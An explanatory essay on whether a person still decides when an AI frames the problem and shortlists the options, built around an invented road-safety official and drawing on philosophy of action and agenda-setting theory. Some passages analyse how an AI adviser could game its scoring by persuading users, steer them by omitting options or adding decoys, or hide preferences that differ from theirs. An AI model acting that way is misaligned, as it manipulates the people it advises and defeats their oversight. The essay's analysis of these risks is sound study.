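# Who decides when an AI supplies the options and the framing

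## How a decision is divided between a person and an AI

People now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help them decide whom to hire, which loans to grant and how to treat patients. In many cases, a recruiter, credit officer or doctor reviews the system's output and gives the final approval. By then the system may have described the problem, found the options, summarized the evidence and ranked one option first. Philosophers, political theorists, lawyers and psychologists disagree about whether the person who approves is still the one deciding. They disagree partly about facts, such as how much people think for themselves at that last step, and partly about what it means to decide.

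In an invented case used throughout, a city official must reduce road deaths. An AI system condenses 400 documents (crash records, engineering studies and letters from residents) into a two-page summary. It also narrows 1,000 possible plans to the four it shows her. She reads the summary, compares the four plans and picks one, which the city carries out.

She arguably made the decision, since nobody forced her and she could have sent all four plans back. But she never saw the other 996, and she knows the 400 documents only through a two-page summary.

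### The stages of a decision

It helps to divide a decision into stages and ask who does what at each, as engineers who study automation have long done. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguished four kinds of work that a machine might take over, namely acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and implementing it. That scheme suits a cockpit, where everyone already knows what the flight is for, but it has no separate stage for working out what the problem is. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026), a classification of the abilities of language models (the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), starts earlier, with framing the problem and specifying the goal. It also treats developing workable courses of action as more than picking from given choices, which is all the official does.

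Combined, these schemes give seven stages: stating the problem, setting objectives, generating options, gathering and summarising evidence, ranking the options, choosing one, and carrying it out. In practice, people return to earlier stages (they may restate the problem after seeing a poor shortlist), but the order is good enough to work with.

AI systems are already used at nearly every stage of a decision. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) reviewed 113 papers in which a language model supports a human decision, and found 17 recurring roles. Medicine was the most common field. The review does not sort the roles by stage, but its descriptions are detailed enough to sort them roughly. Several roles would fit in more than one row.

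| Stage | In the official's case | Roles that language models play |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the problem | "Reduce road deaths" becomes a question about particular roads and causes | Formalizer (turns a description into variables and constraints); decision scaffolder (breaks a task into steps) |
| Setting objectives | How much money and delay the city will accept to save a life | User aligner (fits its output to a person's preferences) |
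| Generating options | 1,000 plans | Alternative perspectives; counterargument (offers the next best answer); minority opinion |
| Gathering and summarising evidence | 400 documents become two pages | Knowledge checker; data processor; communicator; explainer |
| Ranking | 1,000 plans become four | Criteria applicator; judge (rates outputs); model (predicts an outcome) |
| Choosing | The official picks one | Role taker (answers as, say, a radiologist); second opinion; consensus generator; implicit reasoner (raises considerations but withholds an answer) |
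| Carrying out | The city rebuilds junctions or lowers limits | None |

The last row is empty only because the review left out systems that act without a person in between. Such systems are now common in programming. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that people there make most of the decisions about what to do, while the AI makes most of those about how to do it. The row for objectives has few entries because none of the 17 roles involves telling people what to want. A user aligner works from preferences that a person is supposed to have already. Of the 113 papers, 48 combined at least two roles, so one system can cover several consecutive stages.

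Chappidi and colleagues also place the roles on a scale of control. Personas and judges sit towards the AI end because they usually deliver a verdict that a person can simply accept. Data processing sits towards the human end because it is only an intermediate step. The researchers caution, however, that cleaning and structuring data also involve value judgments, which affect what comes out later. This makes the scale harder to use, because a system far from the final choice can still do a lot to determine it.

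Stating the problem is the clearest case. A child-welfare agency that screens phone calls wants to know how likely a child is to come to harm if it does nothing. But its records include children whose risk was lower because the agency helped them. A program trained on the raw records will rate similar children as safe, even though they may need the same help. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked 11 language models to write prediction programs for such situations. Without a hint about this problem, the first six models tested never corrected for it in the child-welfare or healthcare tasks. Five newer models corrected for it in 23% of their child-welfare programs, 2% of their healthcare programs and 78% of their programs for an employment task. When the request spelled out the target, the assumption behind it and the procedure, success rose to 99–100%. The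 models could therefore write the correct programs, but they mostly failed to identify the right target unprompted.

The official could face the same problem. Suppose police already patrol a dangerous road heavily, so few people die there. An AI would miss that road if it looked for the roads with the most deaths rather than the roads where the most people would die without patrols. The two-page summary might read equally well either way. It might even mention the problem, and a busy reader could assume the AI had solved it. In 57% of the newer models' unprompted child-welfare responses, the explanation mentioned the problem but the program did not adequately address it. Experts might not step in either, since professional analysts in a trial that Zhang and Coston cite mostly followed their AI agents on choices of this kind.

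Ranking has a similar hidden part. A standard method breaks a decision into a question, a set of options and a list of criteria, scores each option on each criterion, and adds up the scores after multiplying each by a weight:

total for an option = sum over the criteria of (weight × score)

Suppose lower speed limits score 9 out of 10 for lives saved and 3 for journey times, while rebuilt junctions score 6 and 8. If lives saved have a weight of 0.7 and journey times 0.3, speed limits win by 7.2 to 6.6. With equal weights, the same scores put the junctions ahead by 7 to 6. The choice of criteria and weights can therefore bring objectives back into the ranking, although setting objectives seemed the most human stage. *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025) describes a version of this method in which AI agents representing different stakeholders propose the options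 and criteria and do the scoring.

The *option set* is the collection of alternatives that a person sees when choosing. The official's option set has four members, whatever else was possible. *Framing* is the way a problem, an option or a body of evidence is described, as distinct from its content. In one example from Chappidi and colleagues, a language model explained opposite verdicts on the same scan report, which described a small defect in an artery of the lung. The model described the defect as a sign of a blood clot when explaining a positive verdict, and as something that might fall short of a diagnosis when explaining a negative one.

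Licklider (1960) expected a clearer division in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, an early and influential account of people and computers thinking together. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, fix the criteria and judge the results, while machines did the routine work that prepares the way for a decision. But he expected people to supply the goals "at least in the early years", and thought that in many operations the two contributions might blend too thoroughly for anyone to separate them.

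The official still sets the goal, as Licklider expected, but the AI now supplies the hypotheses (which plans might work) and does much of the judging. *Atria Dawn* (2026), an account of how one team built an AI model with the help of AI agents, describes a similar arrangement. The team's most common pattern for choosing methods was for the AI to propose and a human to select.

### Four questions in one

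"Who decided?" sounds like a single question. It runs together at least four, and they can have different answers in the same case.

The official and the AI both caused the outcome, since the city would have a different plan if she had picked differently or if the AI had screened the 1,000 differently. Causes can also be indirect. In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) traced who shaped the goals in 638 logs of people working with chatbots. They found that people did most of the shaping, but they also distinguished direct contributions, where someone states a requirement, from indirect ones, where a draft, a question or a list of options leads the other party to state it. For example, if the official notices that all four plans rely on cameras and asks for one that doesn't, she contributes the requirement directly, and the AI contributes to it indirectly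 because she would not have thought of it without the shortlist.

The official intended to reduce deaths and to adopt the plan she picked. She did not intend to reject the other 996 plans, because she had never heard of them. Whether the AI intended anything is controversial. The people who built it may have intended something general, such as producing useful shortlists, without considering this city.

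Another question is whose values the decision expresses through the trade-offs built into the plan. Suppose the AI dropped every plan that removed parking spaces, because its scoring gave great weight to local shops. The official might share that priority, or she might be horrified by it and still approve one of the four plans in good faith. The question is harder when she gets the plan she would have wanted, but for reasons she would not accept. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes an experiment designed around this difference between decisions and reasons. Each participant met three AI advisors, all built from that participant's own values. One matched both the decision those values favoured and the reasons for it, another matched only the decision, and the last matched only the reasons. If someone follows the advisor that matches only the decision, it isn't obvious whether the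 decision expresses that person's values or merely coincides with them.

Finally, someone must answer for the decision. If the plan fails, the council and the families of people who die will want an explanation from the official, and "the system ranked it first" will not satisfy them. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), technology executive Tony Bader gives the business examples of a recruiter with an AI-made shortlist, a credit officer with a risk score and a procurement director with a ranked list of suppliers. He argues that the signature on a decision shows who was accountable for it but not who shaped it. That seems right, and finding out that the AI shaped the decision also does not settle who should answer for it.

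So it is possible that the official and the AI both caused the outcome, that the intention was hers, that the decision partly reflected values nobody in the city chose, and that she alone must answer for the result. People who say "she decided" and people who say "the AI decided" may be referring to different parts of this.

### Agents, authors and centaurs

The word *agent* causes trouble, because engineers and philosophers use it differently. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, list seven capacities that make up agency, among them representing the world, pursuing goals, planning, learning and acting without outside control. A system can have each of them to a greater or lesser degree, and on this account even a robot vacuum cleaner has some claim to be an agent. By the same standard the AI in the official's case has a much better claim. But that does not make the decision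 its own. For the question of who decided, an agent is the one whose goals and judgments a decision expresses and who can answer for it. This is a more demanding notion, and it draws on the last three of the four questions. (The phrase "AI agent" keeps its ordinary engineering sense: a system that carries out tasks in several steps.)

*Authorship* is the relation between a person and a decision that makes the decision theirs, and it too comes in degrees. The amount each party produced is a poor measure of it. Kim and colleagues imagine one student who types every word of an essay whose central thesis came from an AI, and another who dictates every goal and constraint and uses the AI as a typist. The second student has the better claim to the essay despite typing less. *PeerPen* (2026), a study of AI help for people who write supportive messages to others in distress, similarly found that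 authorship survived better when the intended meaning came from the writer and the writer kept authority over the wording. When the AI wrote most of the reply first, some participants described their own part as proofreading. Choosing a road-safety plan differs from writing a message, but one can still ask whether the official is closer to an author or a proofreader.

A *centaur*, a word borrowed from chess, is a person and an AI working together on one task with the person nominally in charge. The official and her system make one. "Nominally" leaves open whether she is in charge in any fuller sense, and on that there are six main views. They do not all address the same one of the four questions, which may explain some of the disagreement between them. Applied to her case, they are:

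1. The official decided, because she made the final choice.
2. The power lay with whoever settled which four plans she would see.
3. The decision took place mainly in the search, where 1,000 plans became four.
4. The official and the AI together form a single agent, and the decision belongs to that agent.
5. The decision is hers only if the goals behind it are hers.
6. Even an AI that guides her well dominates her, so long as it has the power to steer her choices and she has no control over that power.

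## The view that whoever makes the final choice is the agent

The simplest answer is that the official decided, because the matter stayed open until she picked a plan. The AI's four proposals would not have changed any roads on their own. People who hold this view can grant that the AI did most of the work, but they deny that this is the same as deciding.

### Acting for a reason

The case for this view starts from what it means to do something on purpose. The philosopher Donald Davidson held that a desire and a belief together explain an action only if they cause it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, Larry goes to the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. He may also want a cream soda and believe that the barber sells it, but that does not explain his trip if only his desire for a haircut led him to go.

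Suppose the official picks lower speed limits. She approves the plan because she wants fewer road deaths and believes lower limits will achieve that. The belief came from an AI's summary, but people get most of their beliefs from outside sources. Larry may have heard about the barber from a neighbour, and it would be odd to conclude that the neighbour decided where Larry had his hair cut.

Elizabeth Anscombe, whose book *Intention* (1957) inspired the main rival to Davidson's theory, began with the question "Why?" instead of a cause. Roughly, a person acts intentionally when she can answer that question with her reason, without first observing herself to find out. *Conceptualizing Agency* (Zhang and Varshney, 2025) gives the example of a man who is moving his pencil to draw a robot, and drawing the robot to express his enthusiasm for people working with AI. The official can answer in the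 same way. She is signing to lower the limits, and lowering the limits to save lives.

Neither account yet explains what changes at the moment of choice. Someone can want clean teeth, believe that a dentist would clean them, and stay at home for years. Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that she also needs an intention, because intentions settle what to do and control conduct as desires do not. He stressed that an intention involves commitment and is more than the strongest desire (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Intention*, 2009). Someone who has formed an intention doesn't reopen the question without good cause, works out the steps and rules out whatever conflicts with them. Once the official adopts the speed-limit plan, she has to pay for signs, brief the police and turn down a bus timetable that assumes the old speeds. She has decided even if no sign goes up for months. Davidson also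 came to accept that intentions can exist before any action, as when someone intends to write a book review but hasn't yet opened the book.

An AI's list doesn't commit anyone in this way. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, explains Anscombe's example of a shopper and a detective who follows him, each with a list. If his list doesn't match the basket, the shopper changes the basket, whereas the detective corrects the list. The AI's plan becomes like the shopper's list only when the official adopts it. Until then, nobody has to fix a road with a high speed limit. This argument would be much weaker if the city carried out the top-ranked plan automatically unless the official objected within a week, because the list would then have consequences without anyone adopting it.

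### Advisers and the power to refuse

Powerful people have always had help with their options. Ministers choose among policies that civil servants draft, and judges sign opinions that their clerks may have written. We still call the results the minister's policy and the judge's ruling. If choosing among options that others had worked on didn't count as deciding, hardly any senior official would have decided anything.

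Zhang and Varshney's account of working with other people suggests a reply. A sailor hauling a rope in a storm may not know the captain's plan, but he can defer to the captain because they share a purpose and the captain could explain how hauling the rope serves it. Zhang and Varshney argue that nobody can defer to an AI in this sense, because it lacks consciousness and so cannot share a purpose or take part in giving and receiving reasons.

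The claim about consciousness is controversial, but a more practical worry does not depend on it. If the official asks why a plan is missing, a human adviser can usually answer, and so can an AI, but she needs to know whether the answer matches what actually shaped the list. Zhang and Coston's experiments give some reason for doubt, since the models' explanations often did not match their programs. Human advisers rationalize too, but a minister may have worked with hers for years and know their biases, such as a dislike of buses.

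The official's authority is a better reason than precedent to call her the agent. She can reject all four plans, ask for one without cameras, or discard the list and hire an engineer, and the AI can't overrule her. This authority matters because, as *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* notes, people may assign responsibility based on someone's authority, duties and opportunities to prevent error as well as on what they caused. If the plan fails, it makes sense to hold responsible the person who could have stopped it. But being able to refuse a list doesn't mean she knows what to ask for instead, so whoever sets the options keeps some power.

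### Tools and competing plans

Some writers on AI have treated this division of labour as a way to keep AI safe. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) criticized a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI for neglecting the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". Both calculate which action would score best on some measure. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows the result to the user, who decides what to do. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can change the settings to get another.

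Karnofsky thought tools were safer because they have no goal that would give them a reason to trick the user. He also expected advanced AI to work this way by default, since practically all software could. That expectation now looks wrong, because programmers routinely give tasks to AI systems that carry them out, and Chai and Railton argue that agency is a core part of how AI systems can become more intelligent. But the official's system still fits his definition of a tool, so the argument about her does not depend on his prediction.

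The engineer Eric Drexler developed the idea further in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected competition to push people into handing over fast tactical decisions to AI, such as those in missile guidance and financial trading. He thought strategy was different because it leaves time to deliberate. An AI that can make an excellent decision can also suggest excellent options, so leaders would gain little by giving up the choice.

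An obvious worry is that the AI will steer them anyway. Drexler's answer depends on what its developers optimize it to do. Suppose a plan would save V lives a year if the official adopted it, p is the chance that she will, and nothing happens if she doesn't. An AI optimized for results would try to maximize

expected lives saved = p × V

An AI scored on the expected results of its advice could raise its score by making the advice more persuasive. It might even promote a worse plan. A plan that would save 10 lives but has a 50% chance of approval scores 5, while one that would save 7 and has a 90% chance scores 6.3. Drexler proposed optimizing advice for its results on the condition that the client accepts it. The AI would then prefer the plan that would save 10 lives, and it would gain nothing by persuading the client.

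He also wanted AI systems to leave difficult trade-offs to people. They could use a Pareto test, which removes a plan only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Lower speed limits and rebuilt junctions would both remain if the limits saved more lives and the junctions saved more time. The official would decide how to weigh lives against time. But with 1,000 plans, dozens might remain, and someone or something would still have to choose which four to show her.

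Drexler himself warned that developers may not build advisers like this. If they compete for users, the systems with the most seductive advice may be the most popular, and he expected that competition would often favour systems that strongly manipulate people's choices. This is a serious limitation, since a city would probably buy its system in that market.

Drexler's later work adds more AI models to the process. In what he calls an "open agency", some models propose plans, others criticize them and help with selection, and others carry out the chosen plan in limited steps. His more recent *Framework for a Hypercapable World* compares this to how institutions already run large projects, with planning teams producing alternatives, decision-makers choosing, and operational units doing the work. Spacecraft have reached the Moon even though no single person understands the whole of a space programme.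 In the AI version, models compete to offer plans, and people choose with help from other AI systems that identify problems and clarify trade-offs.

Competing models would help the official if one found plans that another had wrongly dropped. But they would also bring AI into the final comparison, which was supposed to be her part. Some cities might not want an official to make that comparison at all. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* points out that Drexler says little about when people would want AI agents even though other powerful systems were available.

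### Whose value judgments?

So far the case shows that the official authorized the plan and should answer for it. Zeiser (2024) argues in *Owning Decisions* that the decision may still not be fully hers. He separates *accountability*, which concerns who deserves blame or praise, from *attributability*, which concerns whose values a decision expresses. Even without AI, one person can be accountable for a decision that is attributable to another, as when a manager takes the blame for an employee's decision. This weakens the argument from precedent, because a minister may likewise answer for someone else's choice.

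Zeiser's main example is Susan, a recruiter. On her own, she would look for a good work ethic but be wary of workaholics, and would sometimes put team spirit or specialist skills ahead of diversity. Instead she uses an AI that ranks the applicants. She broadly understands how it works but doesn't know exactly how it weighs experience against education. If she follows its ranking, she may hire someone because of priorities she has never considered. Zeiser calls this an *attributability gap*, which occurs when a tool's built-in values significantly affect a decision and the person using it has not endorsed those values. This can happen even if the AI makes no factual mistake. On his account, it is not enough for Susan to happen to share the AI's priorities, because she must have some insight into what they are.

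Zeiser argues that using AI only to describe the facts would not avoid the problem, because descriptions depend on value judgments too. A system might report that a mole may be cancerous and leave the doctor to decide whether to remove it, watch it or do nothing. But developers still choose what to measure, which data to collect and what counts as fair. Someone must also decide how strong the evidence should be before the system flags a mole, which depends partly on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to operate needlessly. In the official's case, a summary that lists "dangerous roads" might count only deaths and leave out cyclists who survive with serious injuries. If she relied on it, she would be acting on a judgment about whose injuries matter, even if she made every later choice herself.

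Defenders of the final-choice view can reply that people make a judgment their own by adopting it. Nobody invents all their values, and a priority can be the official's own even if she wasn't the first to think of it. Zeiser largely agrees, since endorsement is one of his remedies (another is to let users adjust the tool to their values). The remaining dispute is over how much she must know to endorse something. A defender might say that when she chose to trust the system, she accepted whatever priorities it used, much as a patient accepts a surgeon's methods.

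The view that whoever makes the final choice is the agent seems too simple. Davidson, following Anscombe, held that one action can have several descriptions and be intentional under only some of them. If a man flips a switch to turn on a light and unknowingly alerts a burglar, he turns on the light intentionally but does not alert the burglar intentionally. Similarly, if an AI drops every plan that removes parking from the options it gives an official, and she doesn't know this, she may intentionally adopt lower speed limits, but she does not intentionally put parking ahead of the lives that another plan might have saved.

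This would change if the official learned from the summary that the AI had excluded the parking plans and why. If she signed anyway, she could hardly say that the priority was only the AI's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, in which a man who is paid to pump water into a house learns that the water is poisoned and keeps pumping. He poisons the inhabitants intentionally even though he does not want to harm them.

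But she can't investigate everything. Zeiser accepts that people must rely on scientists and on one another's testimony, and suggests that attributability comes in degrees. He thinks AI may be a harder case because its developers often make design choices by intuition, without setting them out methodically. It seems reasonable to ask less of her about small technical choices than about a rule that removed half the plausible plans.

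### Ten seconds or a day

Drexler suggested that a leader short of time could scan a menu of excellent options and make "a quick, gut choice". If the official does this and approves the top-ranked plan in ten seconds, she still acts intentionally. She wants fewer deaths, believes that approving the plan will help, and can say so. But if someone asks why she preferred speed limits to new junctions, she can say only that the AI ranked them first. Zhang and Varshney's artist is in the same position when he lets an AI draw the robot's arm and someone asks why he shaded it that way.

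A well-known problem for Davidson's theory suggests another way to test the official's choice. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of a man on his rope and believes that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he did not let go on purpose. Some philosophers respond that a person must guide an action for it to be intentional, so that the action would change if the situation changed in relevant ways. The hurried official does guide her signature. But if she would have signed whichever plan the AI ranked first, she is responding to the ranking and hardly at all to the merits of the plans. She decided to follow the AI's recommendation, but it is harder to credit her with judging that lives saved should outweigh longer journeys.

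An official might instead question the list for a day. She asks what the AI excluded, learns about the parking rule and has the AI restore two of the missing plans. She changes the weight on journey times to see whether the junctions move ahead. She reads some of the residents' letters herself. She also picks lower speed limits, so the city does what it would have done if she had decided in ten seconds. But she has considered and accepted the main priorities behind the plan, and can defend it without mentioning its rank.

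The time an official spends on a decision is only a rough guide to whether she judged the values behind it. An official with 20 years' experience who set the weights herself last month might need only ten seconds, while another could spend all day checking costs and never find out about the parking rule. Habit makes such oversights more likely, since people have less reason to check a system with a good record. *The Decision No One Authored* describes the resulting problem as a missing act. We can trace the decision to a person, but she never judged the values that framed it.

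We can still hold the hurried official responsible. The philosopher Eva Schmidt argues, in the Lamarr Institute's *That wasn't me!*, that a person who decides on an AI's recommendation can bear responsibility for the decision if the system explains the recommendation. Without an explanation, a recruiter may have no idea that a recommendation rests on racial bias, and we cannot fairly blame her for discriminating. But we can blame an official for negligence if she could have asked for an explanation and didn't bother, even if the priorities in the plan were never hers.

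The final-choice view is therefore right under fairly demanding conditions. The plan must have no force until the official adopts it, and she must have the time and means to refuse it and get something else. She must also know and accept the main priorities that shaped the options, and her choice must be one she would have changed if the facts or her own priorities had been different. If she meets these last conditions only partly, the decision is partly hers. If she can refuse the plan but knows nothing of the priorities, she has authorized it and must answer for it, but much of the judgment in it came from elsewhere.

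## The view that power lies with whoever sets the options

An official can reject all four plans she is given without knowing that a fifth exists. On this view, her not knowing about the fifth matters more than her right to refuse the four. Whoever decides which options reach her is the *agenda-setter* and can determine much of the outcome without overruling her.

The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote in *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960) that "the definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". He was writing about party politics, where opponents rarely agree even on what the issues are. He thought that any way of organizing politics brings some conflicts into the open and keeps others out.

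### The faces of power

In the early 1960s, many political scientists measured power by studying decisions. Robert Dahl looked at who got their way in New Haven on redevelopment, schools and political nominations. He found that different people prevailed in each area, and concluded that no single elite ran the city. In *Two Faces of Power*, Bachrach and Baratz (1962) objected that this method misses the issues that never come up. They pointed to one of Dahl's own examples, a citizens' commission that had never vetoed the mayor's proposals. Dahl read this as a sign that the commission had almost no power, but they argued that the record of decisions would look the same if it had so much power that the mayor proposed nothing it would dislike.

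Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, called this second face of power "nondecision-making", the practice of limiting decisions to safe issues. They still expected to find somebody with a grievance. Lukes (2021), in *Power*, first published in 1974, argues that power can also prevent the grievance from forming by shaping what people want.

The official could encounter all three. The mayor might order her to drop a plan for cycle lanes despite her objections. Her staff might keep cycle lanes off the list, knowing she would have liked them. Or years of lists without cycle lanes might leave her thinking road safety is about speed and junctions, so that she no longer misses the lanes.

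Nelson Polsby, a defender of Dahl's approach, thought that nobody could properly study events that didn't happen, because there are infinitely many of them for every event that did, and an outside observer can always pick the ones that suit a theory. Lukes replies that a claim about power includes a claim about what people would otherwise have done, and that evidence can support it. He cites Matthew Crenson's 1971 study of two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana, equally polluted and with similar populations. East Chicago, which had several steel companies, acted to clean its air in 1949. Gary, which US Steel had built and dominated, waited until 1962. Crenson argued that the company's reputation for power kept the issue from coming up, even though the company did hardly anything. Gary also had a stronger party organization, which may also explain the delay, but Crenson found a similar pattern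 in interviews with leaders from 51 cities.

Lukes's test is much easier to apply to an AI's shortlist than to a city. Someone can show the official the plans the AI left out and see whether she changes her mind. Polsby was right that most omissions don't matter. Most of the 996 missing plans are probably bad, and leaving one out matters only if she would have chosen it.

### What an agenda-setter can win

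Economists have worked out how much an agenda-setter can gain. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, considered an official body, such as a school board, that has the sole right to propose a budget to voters. It wants to spend as much as possible, perhaps because it sincerely believes in schools. Voters accept or reject the proposal in a single vote, and if they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level set by law.

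Suppose there is one voter, who wants spending of 40, and the fallback is 10. Suppose also that she minds overspending as much as underspending by the same amount. The fallback is 30 away from what she wants, so she will accept anything up to 30 away on the other side:

highest spending she accepts = 40 + (40 − fallback) = 70

The setter knows this and proposes 70, which passes because an indifferent voter in the model votes yes. If the fallback is 0, the setter proposes 80 by the same reasoning. The setter never offers 40, the outcome the voter would like best. In both cases she is free to refuse and acts sensibly, yet she ends up no better off than if the setter had offered nothing.

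The worse the fallback is for the voter, the more the setter wins. Romer and Rosenthal suggested that making agencies justify their budgets from zero, a reform meant to cut spending, could raise it, because voters have good reason to approve an expensive budget if the alternative is no schools at all. A voter might even do better if the agency could spend a certain amount without asking her. If it could spend 30, for example, she would accept no more than 50.

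If the official rejects every plan, the roads stay as they are. If many people are dying on them, almost any plan is better than that, and she may approve one that is far from what she would have picked from all 1,000. Her approval shows that she prefers the plan to the other three and to doing nothing. An urgent problem therefore gives the agenda-setter more power, even if no deadline stops the official from looking further.

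Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, acknowledged that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. In the model, the setter has no competitors, knows exactly what voters will accept, and wants a different outcome than they do. The voters get one yes-or-no vote. An AI that shares the official's aims and shows her the plan she would like best has no reason to exploit a bad fallback.

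### Committees and single choosers

A well-known theorem seems to imply that agenda-setters have even more power. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, McKelvey (1979) proved that when options differ in several respects, a series of majority votes can generally lead from almost any option to almost any other. Someone who controls the agenda can therefore reach nearly any result, including one that is worse for every voter than some alternative.

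Even with only three councillors and three plans, the order of votes can decide which plan wins. The first councillor cares about lives saved and ranks speed limits first, cameras second and rebuilt junctions third. The second cares about journey times and prefers cameras, then junctions, then speed limits. The third cares about privacy and prefers junctions, then speed limits, then cameras. Speed limits beat cameras, cameras beat junctions, and junctions beat speed limits, each by two votes to one. A chair who wants cameras can start with a vote between speed limits and junctions. Junctions win, then lose to cameras. By choosing a different first vote, the chair could get either of the other plans.

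This trick does not work on the official if her preferences are consistent. If she prefers speed limits to cameras and cameras to junctions, she also prefers speed limits to junctions, so she will choose speed limits whatever order she compares the plans in. McKelvey's theorem requires several voters who disagree. But the order could also affect her choice if she compared two plans at a time and picked the one that did better on more criteria. Lives, journey times and privacy would then each count as a vote, like the votes of the three councillors. Adding up weighted scores avoids this problem, because if one plan has a higher total than a second, it also has a higher total than any plan the second beats.

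Even for committees, agenda control has limits. *Limits on Agenda Control*, by Feld, Grofman and Miller, shows that it is much easier to move votes towards the centre of the range of opinion than away from it. But in the model in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, by Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), a setter makes a series of proposals, adapting each to what the legislators have just passed. The setter gets her favourite outcome from any starting point, even though the legislators vote with later rounds in mind. These results would be relevant if the official sent her plan to a council and an AI drafted the amendments.

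### Leaving options out and adding decoys

To steer one consistent person, an agenda-setter has to change what is on the list, most simply by leaving something out. Suppose an AI favours the plan that the official would rank 300th if she could see all 1,000. It can show her that plan and three she would rank lower. She will choose the 300th, as long as she prefers it to doing nothing. This works even if she compares the four carefully and everything the AI tells her about them is true.

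The other way is to add an option that nobody should want. In the earlier scoring example, speed limits got 9 for lives saved and 3 for journey times, while rebuilt junctions got 6 and 8. A second junction scheme that got 5 and 7 would be worse than the first on both counts but would still beat speed limits on journey times. In *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (1982), Huber, Payne and Puto found that such a decoy can make people more likely to choose the option that is better than it in every way, which here is the first junction scheme.

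If 40 out of 100 officials would choose junctions over speed limits without the decoy on the list, and 50 would with it, then at least ten of them have no fixed ranking of the plans. Someone with a fixed ranking might switch to the new option, but would have no reason to switch from one old option to another.

Decoys are easier to detect than omissions. The Pareto test that Drexler recommended would remove the second junction scheme automatically, because the first is better in both respects. But no test of the four listed plans can reveal that a better fifth plan is missing.

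### Options that software removes and creates

Software can change people's options constantly and on a huge scale. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) describes an image generator that removes an option by refusing to draw celebrities, and a social network that creates one by suggesting people to befriend. When Meta put a four-foot boundary around the figures in its virtual world, it made some kinds of harassment impossible instead of punishing them.

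Lazar thinks the importance of such power depends on how strongly it affects people, how many of their choices it reaches and how many people are subject to it. One of his examples is Northpointe, a company whose program predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Its chief executive can influence bail decisions in several parts of the United States, which used to require a change in the law or a court ruling. Similarly, a system that shortlists road plans might have only a modest effect in one city, but if hundreds of cities bought it, a single parking rule in the system could affect streets across a whole country.

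An AI can also change the options by misunderstanding them, which Kops and Tsakas (2026) model formally in *Choice via AI*. Given a menu S, the AI forms its own reading of it, I(S), and recommends whatever it ranks highest in that reading. The reading may leave out items or include ones that were not on the menu. For example, a person who asks for the most interesting economics paper on a subject might get one from a political science journal, because the AI takes "economics" more broadly than she does. The model's main requirement is that if one menu includes everything on another, the AI's reading of the larger menu must include everything in its reading of the smaller.

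If an AI misreads an option, the mistake can hide a disagreement between the AI and the person it advises. Suppose the official prefers speed limits to junctions and junctions to cameras. The AI prefers cameras to speed limits and speed limits to junctions, but it misreads the camera plan as another junction plan. Whenever she gives it a menu with at least two of these plans, it recommends what she would have chosen. Then an engineer corrects the misreading, and the AI starts recommending cameras. Kops and Tsakas prove more generally that an AI's recommendations can all suit a person even though its preferences differ from hers. A record of good recommendations is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, especially if the developer is about to update the system.

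Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that a longer list of options may not solve these problems. Ji takes the term *opting* from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. It means facing a choice that will change one's life, usually permanently, while being aware of the life one is giving up. Selecting an option requires much less. For example, a student who asks an AI about careers and gets 30 suggestions, each with a salary and a chance of success, could choose one without asking what kind of life she wants. Ji calls this the *illusion of opting*. The AI has already shaped her sense of which futures are realistic and worth wanting, much as in Lukes's third kind of power.

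Ji accepts that families, schools and markets have always shaped people's ambitions, but argues that AI is different because it can turn a slow process of trying things out into a quick, confident plan. That is plausible, but Ji supports it with examples and offers no clear way to tell an illusion from a good decision made quickly. The argument also concerns choices that change a person's life, which choosing a road-safety plan rarely does.

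### Power without an agenda

US Steel had an interest in avoiding pollution rules, but the official's AI may have no interests at all. The claim that it has power over her may therefore seem strange.

Bachrach and Baratz held in 1963 that A has power over B only if their values conflict and B complies for fear of losing something. By this definition, an AI that sets the options has no power over the user, because it doesn't threaten her. They added that B still chooses under these conditions, which defenders of the final-choice view would welcome. But the definition seems too narrow here, because an AI that leaves out a plan doesn't need threats when the user can't resist an omission she doesn't know about.

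Lukes defines power more broadly, allowing that people and institutions can exercise it unconsciously and that practices nobody chose can keep issues off the agenda. Suppose an AI learned to make shortlists from plans that past councils adopted. Those councils never proposed removing parking spaces because they were afraid of local shopkeepers, so the AI doesn't propose it either. The shopkeepers would then have power over the official's decision through a system that nobody designed to favour them. The setter model would not predict this, since its answer of 70 depends on assuming that the setter wants more spending. A list made without such a goal can still determine the outcome, but predicting that outcome requires looking at how the system was made.

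Lazar disagrees with Lukes on one point, since Lazar reserves the word "power" for what agents do to one another. An agent, in his sense, need not be conscious or morally responsible. He argues that if the people who design or deploy a system effectively control it, the system is their tool and they hold the power. But if its behaviour comes from its own learning, and it works too fast and on too large a scale for them to control, the system itself may hold the power. He thinks chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are fairly clear cases of this.

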